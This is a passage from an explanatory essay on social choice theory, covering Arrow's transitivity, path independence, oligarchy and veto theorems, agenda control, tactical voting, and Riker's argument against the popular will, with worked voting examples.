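In 1963 Arrow also gave a new reason for requiring transitivity, one that did not assume a group has a mind. He had originally argued that a group's choices should reflect rational choice-making, and Buchanan had objected that this transferred a property of individuals to groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's new argument was that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path by which a group reaches it.

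The economist Charles Plott developed the idea of path independence in 1973. Plott considered groups that divide a long list of options into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose among the winners. The process is path independent if every way of dividing the list leads to the same final choice.

Suppose Congress refers the school-aid question to two committees, each with the same mix of opinion as the whole. One compares no aid with aid to public schools only, and recommends no aid. The other compares aid to public schools only with aid to both kinds of school, and recommends aid to public schools only. Congress then chooses between the two recommendations and adopts no aid. If the first committee had instead compared no aid with aid to both kinds of school, it would have recommended aid to both. Congress would then have chosen between the two kinds of aid and adopted aid to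 public schools only. Whoever assigned the comparisons to the committees would therefore have decided the outcome.

This answers Buchanan's first argument, because a citizen can object to such an outcome without believing that Congress has a mind. His second argument still holds in part. If the losers can always reopen a question, no result is final, and it matters less who arranged the last vote. But someone who can arrange the order of votes can often also prevent the next one, which removes the protection Buchanan saw in shifting majorities. Some decisions, such as demolishing a neighbourhood to build a bridge, also cannot be reversed by next year's majority.

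The official also acts at one point in the sequence. Buchanan gives him a reason to obey the current law, as the latest product of a system in which power changes hands, but no reason to think it is what the people want. Buchanan's own first argument implies that there is no such thing as what the people want.

### A full ranking or a best option

An executor who must build one project does not obviously need a ranking of all of them. Cohen notes that a best option exists under a much weaker requirement than transitivity, called acyclicity, which rules out only cycles of strict preference. Without such cycles, every finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats. Suppose the town prefers the clinic to the bridge and the bridge to the park, but ties the clinic with the park. These preferences are not transitive, because transitivity would require the town to prefer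 the clinic to the park. But the clinic is still the only project at least as good as each of the others, so the executor can build it. If the site is unsuitable for a clinic, he can build the bridge.

The path can still matter. If the town first compares the bridge with the park, the park drops out, and the clinic then beats the bridge. If it first compares the clinic with the bridge, the bridge drops out, and the clinic then ties with the park, so the official would have as much authority to build the park as the clinic.

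Plott showed that to exclude this, the group needs quasi-transitivity, a condition between acyclicity and full transitivity. Strict preferences must carry over from pair to pair, but ties need not. Quasi-transitivity would permit the pattern that full transitivity ruled out for the two people in Arrow's 1950 proof, where the group ranked x above y and tied z with both. Arrow's argument about paths therefore justifies only part of the condition he used it to defend, which raised the question of whether the weaker condition would let a group avoid a dictator.

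### Oligarchs and vetoes

In 1969 the Indian economist Amartya Sen gave a rule that is quasi-transitive, has no dictator, and meets Arrow's remaining conditions. The group ranks one option above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Otherwise the two tie. Sen noted that few people would find the rule attractive. In the school aid example, all three options tie because voters disagree about every pair, so the neutral official may choose any of them.

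Allan Gibbard, then a student, proved that every rule of this kind has a similar defect. Some set of people always get their way when they agree, and when they disagree about two options, the whole group treats the options as tied. According to Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*, Gibbard wrote up the result for a seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught at Harvard in 1968–69. In the published version, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) calls the outcome a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block its business.

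In the proof of Arrow's theorem, transitivity forces one part of a divided bloc to prevail alone. If ties no longer carry over, the group can instead declare a tie between the options that divide the two parts. Neither part then has to win, so the bloc can stop shrinking before it reaches one person, and its remaining members are the oligarchs. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, while Sen's rule makes everyone an oligarch. Between these extremes, a smaller oligarchy leaves fewer ties for the official to break but lets fewer people decide.

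Acyclicity asks for less still, and it leads to vetoes. A case with four people and four options gives the idea.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
| 2 | C | D | A | B |
| 3 | D | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | B | C | D |

Three of the four prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. If any three people can always overrule the fourth, the group's preferences form a strict cycle. To avoid the cycle, the rule must let at least one person block the other three on one of these pairs. The same construction works for any larger group if there are as many options as people. With 100 of each, even a rule that requires 99 votes can produce a cycle.

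In 1972 the economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a result that holds with fewer options. They added a condition much like May's positive responsiveness, under which one person's change of mind can break a tie. With at least three options and four people, any acyclic rule that meets this condition and Arrow's other conditions gives somebody a veto over every pair of options.

A veto is less alarming than a dictatorship, and many constitutions openly grant vetoes. But a policy is hard to describe as the people's will if one person's objection alone could have kept it from ranking above its rival. In Arrow's framework, a blocked comparison usually produces a tie that someone has to break, rather than leaving the existing policy in place.

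### Comparing how strongly people feel

Sen found a broader way to avoid the impossibility by giving the group more information. In a 1970 book, he replaced each person's ranking with numbers that record how much that person gains from each option. But the impossibility remains unless the group can also compare one person's numbers with another's.

The school aid example shows why. Each voter rates the best option 10, the worst 0, and the middle one according to strength of feeling. The 35 opponents of aid give P a 4, the 33 supporters of public schools give B a 6, and the 32 supporters of parochial schools give N a 2. The official then adds up the ratings.

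| How the official weighs the ratings | N | P | B | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's points count equally | 414 | 470 | 518 | Aid to both |
| Points from the 35 count double | 764 | 610 | 518 | No aid |
| Points from the 33 count double | 414 | 800 | 716 | Public schools only |

Each voter's own ratings stay the same in every row, and only the exchange rate between one person's points and another's changes. If it makes no sense to say that one person cares twice as much as another, no row is more accurate than the others, and a rule that depends on the choice of row has no basis. If such comparisons do make sense, they produce a definite ranking instead of a cycle.

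Somebody must then set the rate. Even equal weights, which look neutral, assume that the gap between best and worst is the same size for everyone. A childless voter with a mild dislike of federal spending would count for as much as a parent whose children's school will close without aid. One can defend that on grounds of political equality, but an official who chose equal weights would still be deciding how to treat people, and so adding a value of his own.

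A shared scale does not determine which formula to use either. Classical utilitarians add up the gains, so they would choose aid to both in the first row. Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the worst off, but on these ratings it would not rank any option above another, because each leaves one bloc at zero.

Arrow resisted richer information partly because he thought welfare judgments should rest on behaviour that others can observe, and in 1963 he defended independence for that reason. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames this on logical positivism, the doctrine that only verifiable statements have meaning, and argues that it did great harm to welfare economics. Though a philosopher may well be free to compare feelings that nobody can observe, an official has more reason to want evidence that citizens can check, because without it they cannot tell whether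 he is weighing their feelings or his own.

Grades may provide such evidence without measuring feelings. Voters call each option good, acceptable or bad, and the official ranks the options by their median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that this method can satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, and reports that Arrow came to see its promise late in life. But the method works only if voters mean the same thing by each grade. Suppose every school-aid voter calls the first choice good, the second acceptable and the third bad. All three options then have a median grade of acceptable. If the 33 supporters of public schools call their second choice good as well, aid to both kinds of school wins, with 65 grades of good. Those supporters may think better of their second choice than other voters think of theirs, or they may only use the word "good" more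 freely. When voters may have very different standards for each grade, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

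## How agendas and tactical votes decide outcomes, 1967 to 1981

Bergson's neutral official knew every citizen's ranking but had no statute to follow. Real officials usually receive a decision that has already been made, after other people have chosen which options to vote on and in what order. In the invented school-aid cycle, the chair could determine which of three laws passed by setting the order of the votes. A budget allows far more options, because it can give any sum to roads and any sum to schools. Between 1967 and 1981, economists and political scientists worked out how majority voting behaves with such choices and how much the result depends on who controls the agenda.

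### Policy as a point on a map

Suppose a town is deciding how to change its spending on roads and schools. Each policy is a point with two coordinates, so (2, 1) means $2 million more for roads and $1 million more for schools, and (−3, 1.5) means $3 million less for roads and $1.5 million more for schools. A voter's ideal point is the policy that voter likes best. In the simplest version of the model, voters prefer whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point.

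With a single issue and Black's single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other policy. In 1967 Charles Plott showed that a stable choice requires much more when there are two or more issues. Suppose the number of voters is odd and a policy is the ideal point of exactly one of them. No other policy can beat it if the remaining voters can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. Any change then displeases the voter in the middle and pleases at most one member of each pair, so its supporters never reach a majority. If the voters can't be paired this way, some other policy beats it.

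Five voters with ideal points at (2, 2), (0, 2), (5, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 6) meet the condition. The voters at (0, 2) and (5, 2) are on opposite sides of (2, 2), as are those at (2, 0) and (2, 6), and no policy beats (2, 2). If the voter at (5, 2) decides to support spending another half a million on schools, and so moves to (5, 2.5), this small change on one issue is enough for the policy (1.99, 2.1) to beat (2, 2) by three votes to two.

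Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) express Plott's condition with median lines in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and a policy is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. If three voters' ideal points form a triangle, each side of the triangle lies on a median line. No point lies on all three lines, so every policy loses to some other. This happens because two voters both gain when a policy off the line through their ideal points moves straight towards that line.

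### From the centre to anywhere

Suppose voter A's ideal point is (0, 0), B's is (4, 0) and C's is (2, 4). The town's policy starts at (2, 1), and someone proposes four changes, one after another. Each voter prefers the policy with the smaller squared distance from their ideal point. The squared distance from (x, y) to (a, b) is (x − a)² + (y − b)².

| Policy | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the policy before |
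|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 9 | Starting point |
| (0.5, 2) | 4.25 | 16.25 | 6.25 | A and C |
| (4, 3) | 25 | 9 | 5 | B and C |
| (2.5, −2.4) | 12.01 | 8.01 | 41.21 | A and B |
| (−3, 1.5) | 11.25 | 51.25 | 31.25 | A and C |

Each of the four changes passes by two votes to one, and A and C each vote for three of them, yet all three voters like the last policy less than the first. A proposal to return to (2, 1) would pass unanimously, so the proposer has to end the voting before anyone can make it. An official who then cut the road budget by 3 million would be carrying out a properly adopted decision that no voter prefers to the original policy.

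The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the example is typical. His theorem applies when voters decide two or more issues and prefer policies closer to their own ideal. If every policy can be beaten by another, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) showed that the same holds for almost any two policies under much weaker assumptions. Each voter's preferences must vary continuously across policies, and no two voters may have the same preferences over even a small region. The series of votes can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative, as it does in the example.

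The political scientist Norman Schofield reached a related result in 1978. He assumed that preferences are smooth enough for calculus and found conditions under which policy can move along a continuous path, with a majority supporting each small step. Jeffrey Banks later corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs.

Arrow had shown that majority rule fails for some preference profiles. When policy varies continuously over several issues, it fails for nearly all of them. The resulting cycles include almost every possible policy, so there is no small group of leading policies from which an official could infer roughly what the majority wants. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) report in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that some scholars thought such results ruled out a science of politics, while others were less alarmed.

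### What the agenda setter needs

The theorems establish that a path exists. To use it, an agenda setter needs favourable conditions, most of which McKelvey acknowledged and Feld and colleagues examined.

The agenda setter must know what everyone wants, and voters must act on small differences. The last vote in the example brings policy only slightly closer to A, from a distance of 3.47 to 3.35. If A doesn't think that gain is worth voting for change, the sequence of changes ends one step early.

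The setter also needs voters who can't foresee the later votes, or who ignore them. Suppose the setter has to publish the whole list of proposals in advance. A prefers (0.5, 2) to the starting point, (2, 1), but can see that (0.5, 2) will lose to (4, 3) in the next round and that every later policy is worse for A than (2, 1). So A votes with B to keep (2, 1), which then defeats each remaining proposal, and policy never moves. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved a general limit of this kind in 1984. When voters know a fixed agenda and look ahead, the setter cannot reach any policy that the status quo "covers". Policy X covers policy Y if X beats Y, beats everything Y beats, and beats or ties everything Y ties.

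Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America usually restrains the setter further by including the status quo in the last vote. In the example, the last vote would then be between (−3, 1.5) and (2, 1), and (2, 1) would win by three votes to none. The setter can therefore obtain only policies that a majority prefers to the status quo.

The outcome still depends on who writes the proposal. If A may put one proposal against (2, 1), A can offer (0.7, 1.4), and C will support it, so road spending rises by 0.7 million. If B has that right, B can offer (3.3, 1.4), which C will also support, and road spending rises by 3.3 million.

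Distance from the centre also matters. Feld and colleagues measure it with the "yolk", the smallest circle that meets every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the electorate, and its radius shows how far the voters are from Plott's perfect balance. In the example, the yolk is the circle that fits inside the triangle of ideal points, with its centre near (2, 1.24) and a radius of about 1.24. One majority vote can never move policy outwards by more than the yolk's diameter, though moving it back towards the centre is much easier. Getting from (2, 1) to (−3, 1.5) therefore takes at least two votes here, but would take at least 24 if the yolk had the same centre and a radius of 0.1.

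Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably produce results in the central area, so "anything can happen" is a poor forecast for a legislature with ordinary rules and alert members. But the central area may contain many policies, and the voters' preferences alone do not determine which one is chosen.

### The flying club

Plott had a chance to try agenda design on a real group. He and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft, and they published an account of the case in 1977. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978) reports that earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members held strong, conflicting opinions about these, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

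*Dimensions of Parallelism* (Plott, 1986) looks back on an agenda designed to get a club to choose the fleet that one member liked best. No other member knew this purpose. The theory behind the agenda was untested, and its designers knew little about what most members wanted, but the club used it and chose that fleet.

Plott and Levine studied votes in which each question divides the remaining options into sets and the group chooses which set to keep. A member may vote for the set that contains a favourite or against the set that contains the worst option, so Plott and Levine assigned probabilities to different ways of deciding. An invented club of 100 members shows how the questions can affect the outcome.

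| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Small planes | Mixed fleet | Large planes |
| 20 | Mixed fleet | Small planes | Large planes |
| 40 | Large planes | Mixed fleet | Small planes |

The mixed fleet would beat either rival by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose members vote in the first round for the set of options that contains their favourite. If the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, 80 say yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet, and small planes then beat large ones by 60 to 40. If the chair first asks whether to buy only large planes, 60 say no, and the mixed fleet then beats small planes.

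Preferences here are single-peaked and there is no majority cycle, so on one common definition the club has a definite will. A treasurer who faithfully ordered small planes would be acting against that will because of how the chair worded the first question. Under Black's result, the median choice wins when members compare options in pairs, but members don't make those comparisons under an agenda of this kind.

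A single meeting can't show what would have happened under another agenda, so Plott and Levine ran laboratory experiments. They paid participants according to the option their group chose, which gave them preferences much like those some club members had reported in a questionnaire circulated after the club's decision. They altered these preferences slightly to make the outcome harder to control through the agenda, and used fewer options than the club had faced. The options were labelled with letters so that feelings about aircraft wouldn't interfere. Participants knew only their own payments. The agenda had the same mathematical form as the club's.

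When the experimenters changed the agenda but kept the preferences the same, the groups' decisions changed. This comparison is much stronger evidence of the agenda's influence than the club's meeting. Plott and Levine claimed only that the agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances". They did not know where that range ended or exactly which principles explained the influence.

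Plott thought nobody could ever establish whether the agenda had determined the club's own choice. To infer that it had, one must assume that the members' preferences were close to those in the experiments, and that members turned them into votes as the participants did. New experiments can test other preferences, but it is harder to check whether people arguing about their own planes vote like people playing for money. The questionnaire is also open to doubt, because members who already know the result may remember their earlier wishes differently.

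### Ballots that do not show preferences

Voter A stopped the policy from moving further across the map by voting against a proposal that A preferred to the policy in force. Anyone who inferred A's preference from that vote would get it backwards. Until now it was safe to assume that everyone votes sincerely, but no ordinary voting rule can guarantee that voting sincerely is always in a voter's interest.

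Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that select a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. Suppose at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. Then, for some combination of rankings, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. If f is the rule and ≽₁ is voter 1's true ranking, voter 1 gains by submitting ≽₁′ instead when f(≽₁′, ≽₂, …, ≽ₙ) ≻₁ f(≽₁, ≽₂, …, ≽ₙ).

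For example, a council of three could use the Borda count to choose among a clinic, a library, a park and a bridge, with each councillor giving 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and 0 to their last. Councillors 2 and 3 both rank the options clinic, library, bridge, park. Councillor 1's true ranking is park, library, clinic, bridge.

| Councillor 1's ballot | Clinic | Library | Park | Bridge |
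|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: park, library, clinic, bridge | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| False: library, park, bridge, clinic | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Councillor 1 prefers the library to the clinic, and the false ballot is enough to get it. An official who sees it can't tell it from the honest ballot of someone who loves libraries and thinks a clinic would be the worst use of the money, so the official receives the same instruction from two different sets of opinions.

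One proof derives the result from Arrow's theorem. Suppose nobody can ever gain from a false ballot, and the rule never chooses an option when everyone prefers the same other option. We can then build a group ranking of x and y by moving both to the top of every voter's list, keeping each voter's order between them, and ranking whichever one the rule chooses above the other.

Suppose one voter rearranges the options below the top two, and the winner changes from x to y. The voter would have done better by keeping the old list if they prefer x, or by submitting the new list from the start if they prefer y. Either way, a false ballot helps, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. The group's ranking of x and y therefore cannot depend on other options, as Arrow's independence condition requires. The ranking also satisfies his remaining positive conditions, so by his theorem somebody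 is a dictator.

One exception is majority rule with two options, where a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Another is choosing the median of the reported favourites when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Someone whose favourite lies to the right of the median changes nothing by claiming to be further right, and can only move the result away from that favourite by claiming to be on the left. The town could choose the median on roads and the median on schools separately, provided that each voter's favourite spending on one issue never depends on spending on the other. If such dependence is possible, even slightly, the only rules that never reward false reports and always choose a unanimous favourite are dictatorial.

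The theorem shows only that in at least one profile, some voter can gain by casting a false ballot. It doesn't show that such profiles are common, and a voter needs to know a good deal about other people's ballots to exploit one. A legislator who knows how colleagues will vote is better placed to do so than a citizen among millions, who rarely has that knowledge or much chance of changing the result.

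Tactical voting adds a second problem for anyone trying to carry out the people's will faithfully. Besides the doubt about whether such a will exists, the ballots may not reveal a Condorcet winner even when there is one. Honest voting would not always help, because voters protected A from the agenda setter by looking ahead. Voters who refuse to vote tactically leave a more accurate record of their preferences, but they also give the setter more power over the result.

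### Stability from committees and procedures

Policy in legislatures seems fairly stable. Budgets resemble those of the year before, and many laws last for decades. Shepsle offered an explanation in 1979, which he and Weingast developed in 1981. The theorems describe pure majority rule, in which any proposal can challenge any other. Real legislatures divide subjects among committees and restrict who may propose what, which keeps many proposals that would defeat an existing policy from reaching a vote.

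Suppose the town council must vote on roads and schools separately. The median of the three ideal points is 2 for roads and 0 for schools, so policy settles at (2, 0). No permitted proposal can beat it. A and C would both prefer (1.5, 1), but the rules forbid changing roads and schools at once. Political scientists call such a policy a structure-induced equilibrium because it is stable only under that set of rules.

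A committee that can keep a subject off the agenda produces a different result. Suppose C runs the schools committee, and the council cannot vote on school spending unless C allows it. If policy starts at (2, 1), C knows that A and B would use any vote on schools to eliminate the increase. C therefore doesn't allow a vote, and policy stays at (2, 1).

Both results are stable, and a court or an agency can treat either as settled law. Shepsle and Weingast therefore answer the worry that majority rule must produce endless change. They do less to restore the idea of a popular will, because the same voters raise school spending by a million under one set of rules and leave it unchanged under the other.

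### Disagreement about the rules

William Riker was an American political scientist who made the theorems central to a 1982 book on democracy. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he accepted that political scientists should study institutions, but doubted that institutions could remove the instability. He called institutions "congealed tastes". People choose rules partly for the policies they expect from them, so a dispute about policy can become a dispute about procedure, as it would if Bergson's official asked the citizens to choose his voting rule.

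The same dispute could arise in the town. Suppose a third rule would let A, as mayor, offer one package covering both issues as an alternative to (2, 0). A could then propose (0.3, 0.5), which A and C both prefer to (2, 0). The last three columns again give squared distances.

| Rule | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C can keep schools off the agenda | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| The council votes on each issue separately | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
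| The mayor may offer one package instead | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.34 | 13.94 | 15.14 |

If the voters judge the rules by their results, A and B prefer separate votes to C's control over schools, A and C prefer the mayor's package to separate votes, and B and C prefer C's control to the mayor's package. Majority preferences now form a cycle over the rules instead of the policies, so the winner depends on who arranges the vote on procedure.

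Riker's argument is strongest when people can foresee a rule's results, as they can here. A procedure that will govern thousands of future decisions is harder to judge, because people who lose under it today may benefit from it next year, so they may agree on it more easily. Many rules also require more than a simple majority to change. For these reasons, procedures are likely to change more slowly than policies, which is consistent with Riker's description of them as "unstable constants".

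Later writers tried to explain why rules last even though people disagree about them. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes a response to Riker's concern that treats the rules themselves as part of a larger equilibrium. People follow the rules because they would gain nothing by stopping while others continue. Ordeshook, in *Constitutional stability*, draws on Russell Hardin's similar idea that a constitution coordinates people's behaviour instead of recording a contract among them. For example, drivers who wish their country had chosen the other side of the road still have every reason to keep to the side everyone else uses.

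This helps explain how a constitution can survive without everyone's approval, and why its survival is weak evidence that the people want the policies it produces. The town's official may have excellent grounds for carrying out (2, 0), because the council adopted it lawfully and residents may accept the council's procedures as fair. But the three voters' preferences are just as compatible with (2, 1) and (0.3, 0.5). Even if the official follows the council's decision exactly, he is carrying out the choices of the people who wrote the rules and those who decided what the council could vote on.

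## Riker's case against the popular will, 1982 to 1986

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker combined the results on cycles, agendas and tactical voting into an argument about what elections can mean. He had once believed that voting reveals what the people want. In a review of the book for the Cato Institute, the economist Pierre Lemieux quotes him as saying that it took twenty years of reflection on Black's and Arrow's discoveries to change his mind.

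The economist Joseph Schumpeter had attacked the idea of a popular will in the 1940s, arguing that most citizens have confused and unsettled political opinions. Ingham (2013) points out in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* that Riker's argument doesn't need this premise. It applies even if every citizen has a complete and well-considered ranking.

### The argument step by step

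Riker's central argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable voting methods can give different results from the same preferences.
2. Every method violates some reasonable standard of fairness, so nothing shows which result is right.
3. Under any method, someone may be able to change the result by voting tactically or controlling the agenda.
4. Nobody can tell from the result whether this has happened.
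5. Therefore, nobody can read a result as a statement of the popular will.

Riker supported his first premise with a thought experiment, quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* (2014). In it, Zeus knows every voter's true tastes but still can't predict the group's choice unless he also knows the voting method. Bergson's neutral official was in much the same position.

Riker wrote that a group's choice is "sometimes" as much a product of the method as of what people want, and that we usually don't know for sure when this happens. His conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise, because if we could identify the distorted results, we could trust the rest.

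### Fifty-five ballots and five winners

A classroom example by the American mathematician Joseph Malkevitch supports the first premise. In *Who Should Win This Election* (1999), he gave students the ballots of 55 voters who had ranked five candidates and asked them to name the winner.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
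| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Five well-known methods each elect a different candidate, as the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* explains.

| Method | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices | A 18, B 12, C 10, D 9, E 6 | A |
| Two-way runoff between the leaders | B beats A, 37 to 18 | B |
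| Elimination of the lowest, round by round | E, D and B drop out in turn, then C beats A, 37 to 18 | C |
| Borda count: 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points | D 136, E 134, C 107, B 101, A 72 | D |
| One-to-one majority votes | E beats A 37 to 18, B 33 to 22, C 36 to 19 and D 28 to 27 | E |

The ballots contain no majority cycle. Head-to-head majorities rank the candidates E, D, C, B, A, so E is the Condorcet winner. Counting first choices gives the reverse order. Riker's first premise would therefore still hold even if majority cycles never occurred.

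His second premise is harder to judge, because E has a good claim to be the right answer. Every voter ranks E third or higher, and E would still win its one-on-one votes if any other candidate withdrew. By contrast, if C withdrew, the Borda count would elect E instead of D, and plurality would elect B instead of A, according to University of Wisconsin notes on the example.

However, only six voters rank E first, and E beats D by a single vote. Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) gives a simpler case in which the Condorcet winner looks less attractive. Suppose 51 voters rank three options A, B, C, while 35 rank them B, C, A and 14 rank them C, B, A. A beats each rival by 51 to 49, although 49 voters rank A last. Everyone ranks B first or second, and B wins the Borda count. Someone who prefers B here cannot defend E in Malkevitch's example just by saying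 that E wins every one-to-one vote.

The second premise is therefore plausible for D and E but much less so for A, whom 37 of the 55 voters rank last. A defender of the popular will could reasonably say that these voters want D or E, while admitting that nobody can say which.

Malkevitch's ballots are invented, but Riker retold a real case in which scientists had ranked possible flight paths for a space mission and five voting methods would have picked three different winners. Mackie replies that common methods tend to agree on real preferences.

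### What a result can hide

An official cannot tell a false ballot from an honest one, as the councillor's vote for the library showed, and a few false ballots can change a result. If the 55 voters use the Borda count and two of the four who rank the candidates E, B, D, C, A move D to the bottom, D's score drops to 132 and E wins with 134. Control over who stands is just as hard to detect. If a friend of E persuades C to withdraw, E wins, and nobody can tell from the published count that the friend intervened.

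In another method, which Riker thought might be the most common, a politician who is losing on the existing issues raises a new one that splits the majority. Riker's most disputed example was Abraham Lincoln's use of slavery to divide the Democrats. Everyone may vote sincerely on the new issue, so even a complete record of honest preferences would not reveal the manoeuvre.

Riker concluded that manipulated results are meaningless because someone has manipulated them, and that the others are meaningless "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes this passage in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* on Bet On It, objects that Riker treats a possibility as a fact.

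Mackie also finds a mistake in Riker's logic. Even if any single vote could involve undetected manipulation, it doesn't follow that all votes together could, just as any lottery ticket may win but they cannot all win. Over many votes on related questions, observers can learn roughly what people want by comparing what they say, how they vote and what they do when circumstances change.

Riker's own historical research also supports this view, because to argue that a leader had manipulated a vote, he had to work out what the participants really wanted. If historians can sometimes do this, the fourth premise holds when an observer knows only the result, but not always when the observer has other evidence. An agency that receives only a statute and a vote count would still have trouble working out what the participants wanted, since it usually lacks the historian's evidence and time.

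Riker also failed to separate two commonly confused questions about the popular will, whether it exists and whether it can be discovered. The differences between voting methods cast doubt on its existence, because even someone with all the information could not say what the popular will is. Hidden manipulation only makes a popular will harder to discover. Yet Riker wrote, in a passage that Ingham quotes, that if voting doesn't reveal a will, "there is nothing to be commanded". That does not follow, because a will can exist even if voting fails to reveal it.

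### Two interpretations of voting

Riker attacked what he called the populist interpretation of voting, which holds that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Many people would call this democracy. By "populist" he did not mean the style of politics in which a leader attacks elites on behalf of ordinary people.

Riker defended what he called the liberal interpretation of voting, which he traced to James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution. "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more," he wrote. In this view, an election only has to let voters remove the people in office, and need not show what the voters want.

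An executor could accept either interpretation and usually carry out the same orders, but for different reasons. Suppose the 55 voters elect a mayor by plurality. A wins and orders the town clerk to close the library.

On the populist interpretation, the order binds the clerk because it expresses what the people want. Since 37 of the 55 voters ranked A last, a conscientious clerk might decide that the order does not express any popular will and refuse to carry it out. But the clerk could not follow the people's true choice instead, because B, C, D and E would each have won under some reasonable method. If Riker is right, no order from any of the five would bind the clerk as an expression of what the people want.

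Riker worried more about officials who are too sure that the winner speaks for the people. They may help the winner push aside a court or legislature that seems to obstruct the popular will. He wrote that populism gives rulers "a built-in justification for tyranny". In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reproduces, he named the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century as the main defence.

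On the liberal interpretation, the order binds the clerk because the voters can remove A at the next election. The clerk doesn't need to know what the people think about the library, or whether they share a view of it. It also doesn't matter that another voting method would have elected a different mayor, as long as A won under the rules in force.

This is a firmer basis for obedience, but it depends on the next election taking place, so it doesn't support obeying an order to cancel that election. The clerk can tell residents who complain about the library that a lawful mayor ordered its closure and that they may vote the mayor out, but can no longer say that the people wanted it closed. Of the four assumptions behind the transmission belt, the liberal interpretation drops the first three, which concern the people's will and its passage into law, and keeps the requirement that officials carry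 out their instructions unchanged.

### If results are arbitrary, so are removals

In 1985 the California Institute of Technology held a conference that was partly a celebration of Riker's work. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman presented a paper there criticizing that work (Schwartzberg 2015, *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*). Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn published their criticisms the following year.

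They objected that Riker's argument against populism also undermines his liberalism. Voters remove officials by voting, so if voting results are arbitrary, removals are arbitrary too. Suppose A is the mayor and stands for re-election. Plurality keeps A in office, while each of the other four methods removes A, even though the voters' opinions of A are the same.

An official has little reason to fear a removal that is unrelated to how he behaves. Suppose misconduct is worth G to an official and losing office would cost him L. Let p be his chance of removal if he misbehaves and q his chance if he behaves well. Fear of removal deters him only if

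(p − q) × L > G.

If removals are completely arbitrary, p equals q and the left side is zero. The threat of removal then deters no misconduct that brings any gain, however much the official wants to keep his job.

Riker's best answer is that results can be arbitrary within limits and still be related to conduct. A mayor whom every voter ranks below the same rival loses under all five methods, apart from ties. If stealing from the town moves voters towards that ranking, p is larger than q, and the threat of removal has some force. Two-candidate elections also help because the common methods then agree, though someone has to decide who the challenger is.

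The answer is good, but it requires Riker to soften his claim and accept that a lopsided vote can show that the electorate rejects an official. A populist can then say the same about policy. If 50 of the 55 voters prefer a clinic to a bridge, the vote is evidence of what they want, just as a vote to dismiss the mayor is. Riker seems to have allowed for this, because he made an exception for "substantial unanimity" when he denied that voting can reveal the public interest. His argument would then apply only to divided electorates, in which the choice of method can matter.

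Riker could avoid this concession by defending random removal itself. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) quotes the political scientist John Mueller, who approved of Riker's description of elections as an intermittent, sometimes random, "even perverse" popular veto. Riker thought such a veto could still prevent tyranny and make officials responsive. Random removal could prevent tyranny because nobody could count on holding power for long, though term limits would prevent a long tyranny more reliably. But random removal could not make officials responsive, because an official who faces the same risk whatever he does has no incentive to respond to anyone.

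The philosopher Joshua Cohen, the discussant for Coleman's paper, thought Riker had set liberalism too easy a test. Elections can remove officials, but so can coups and revolutions. According to Knowledge Should Be Free's summary of his article (2020), Cohen argued that a liberal must show that elections control state power better than these alternatives do. A natural argument would be that elections remove the right officials more often, but this again requires election results to carry some information.

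It is also hard to say what "responsive" means when majorities form a cycle. Ingham shows that any account of responsive government that covers such cases must allow the government to do at least one of three things: treat citizens unequally, sometimes adopt a policy that everyone thinks is worse than another, or sometimes switch from one policy to a second just after the first has gained support against the second.

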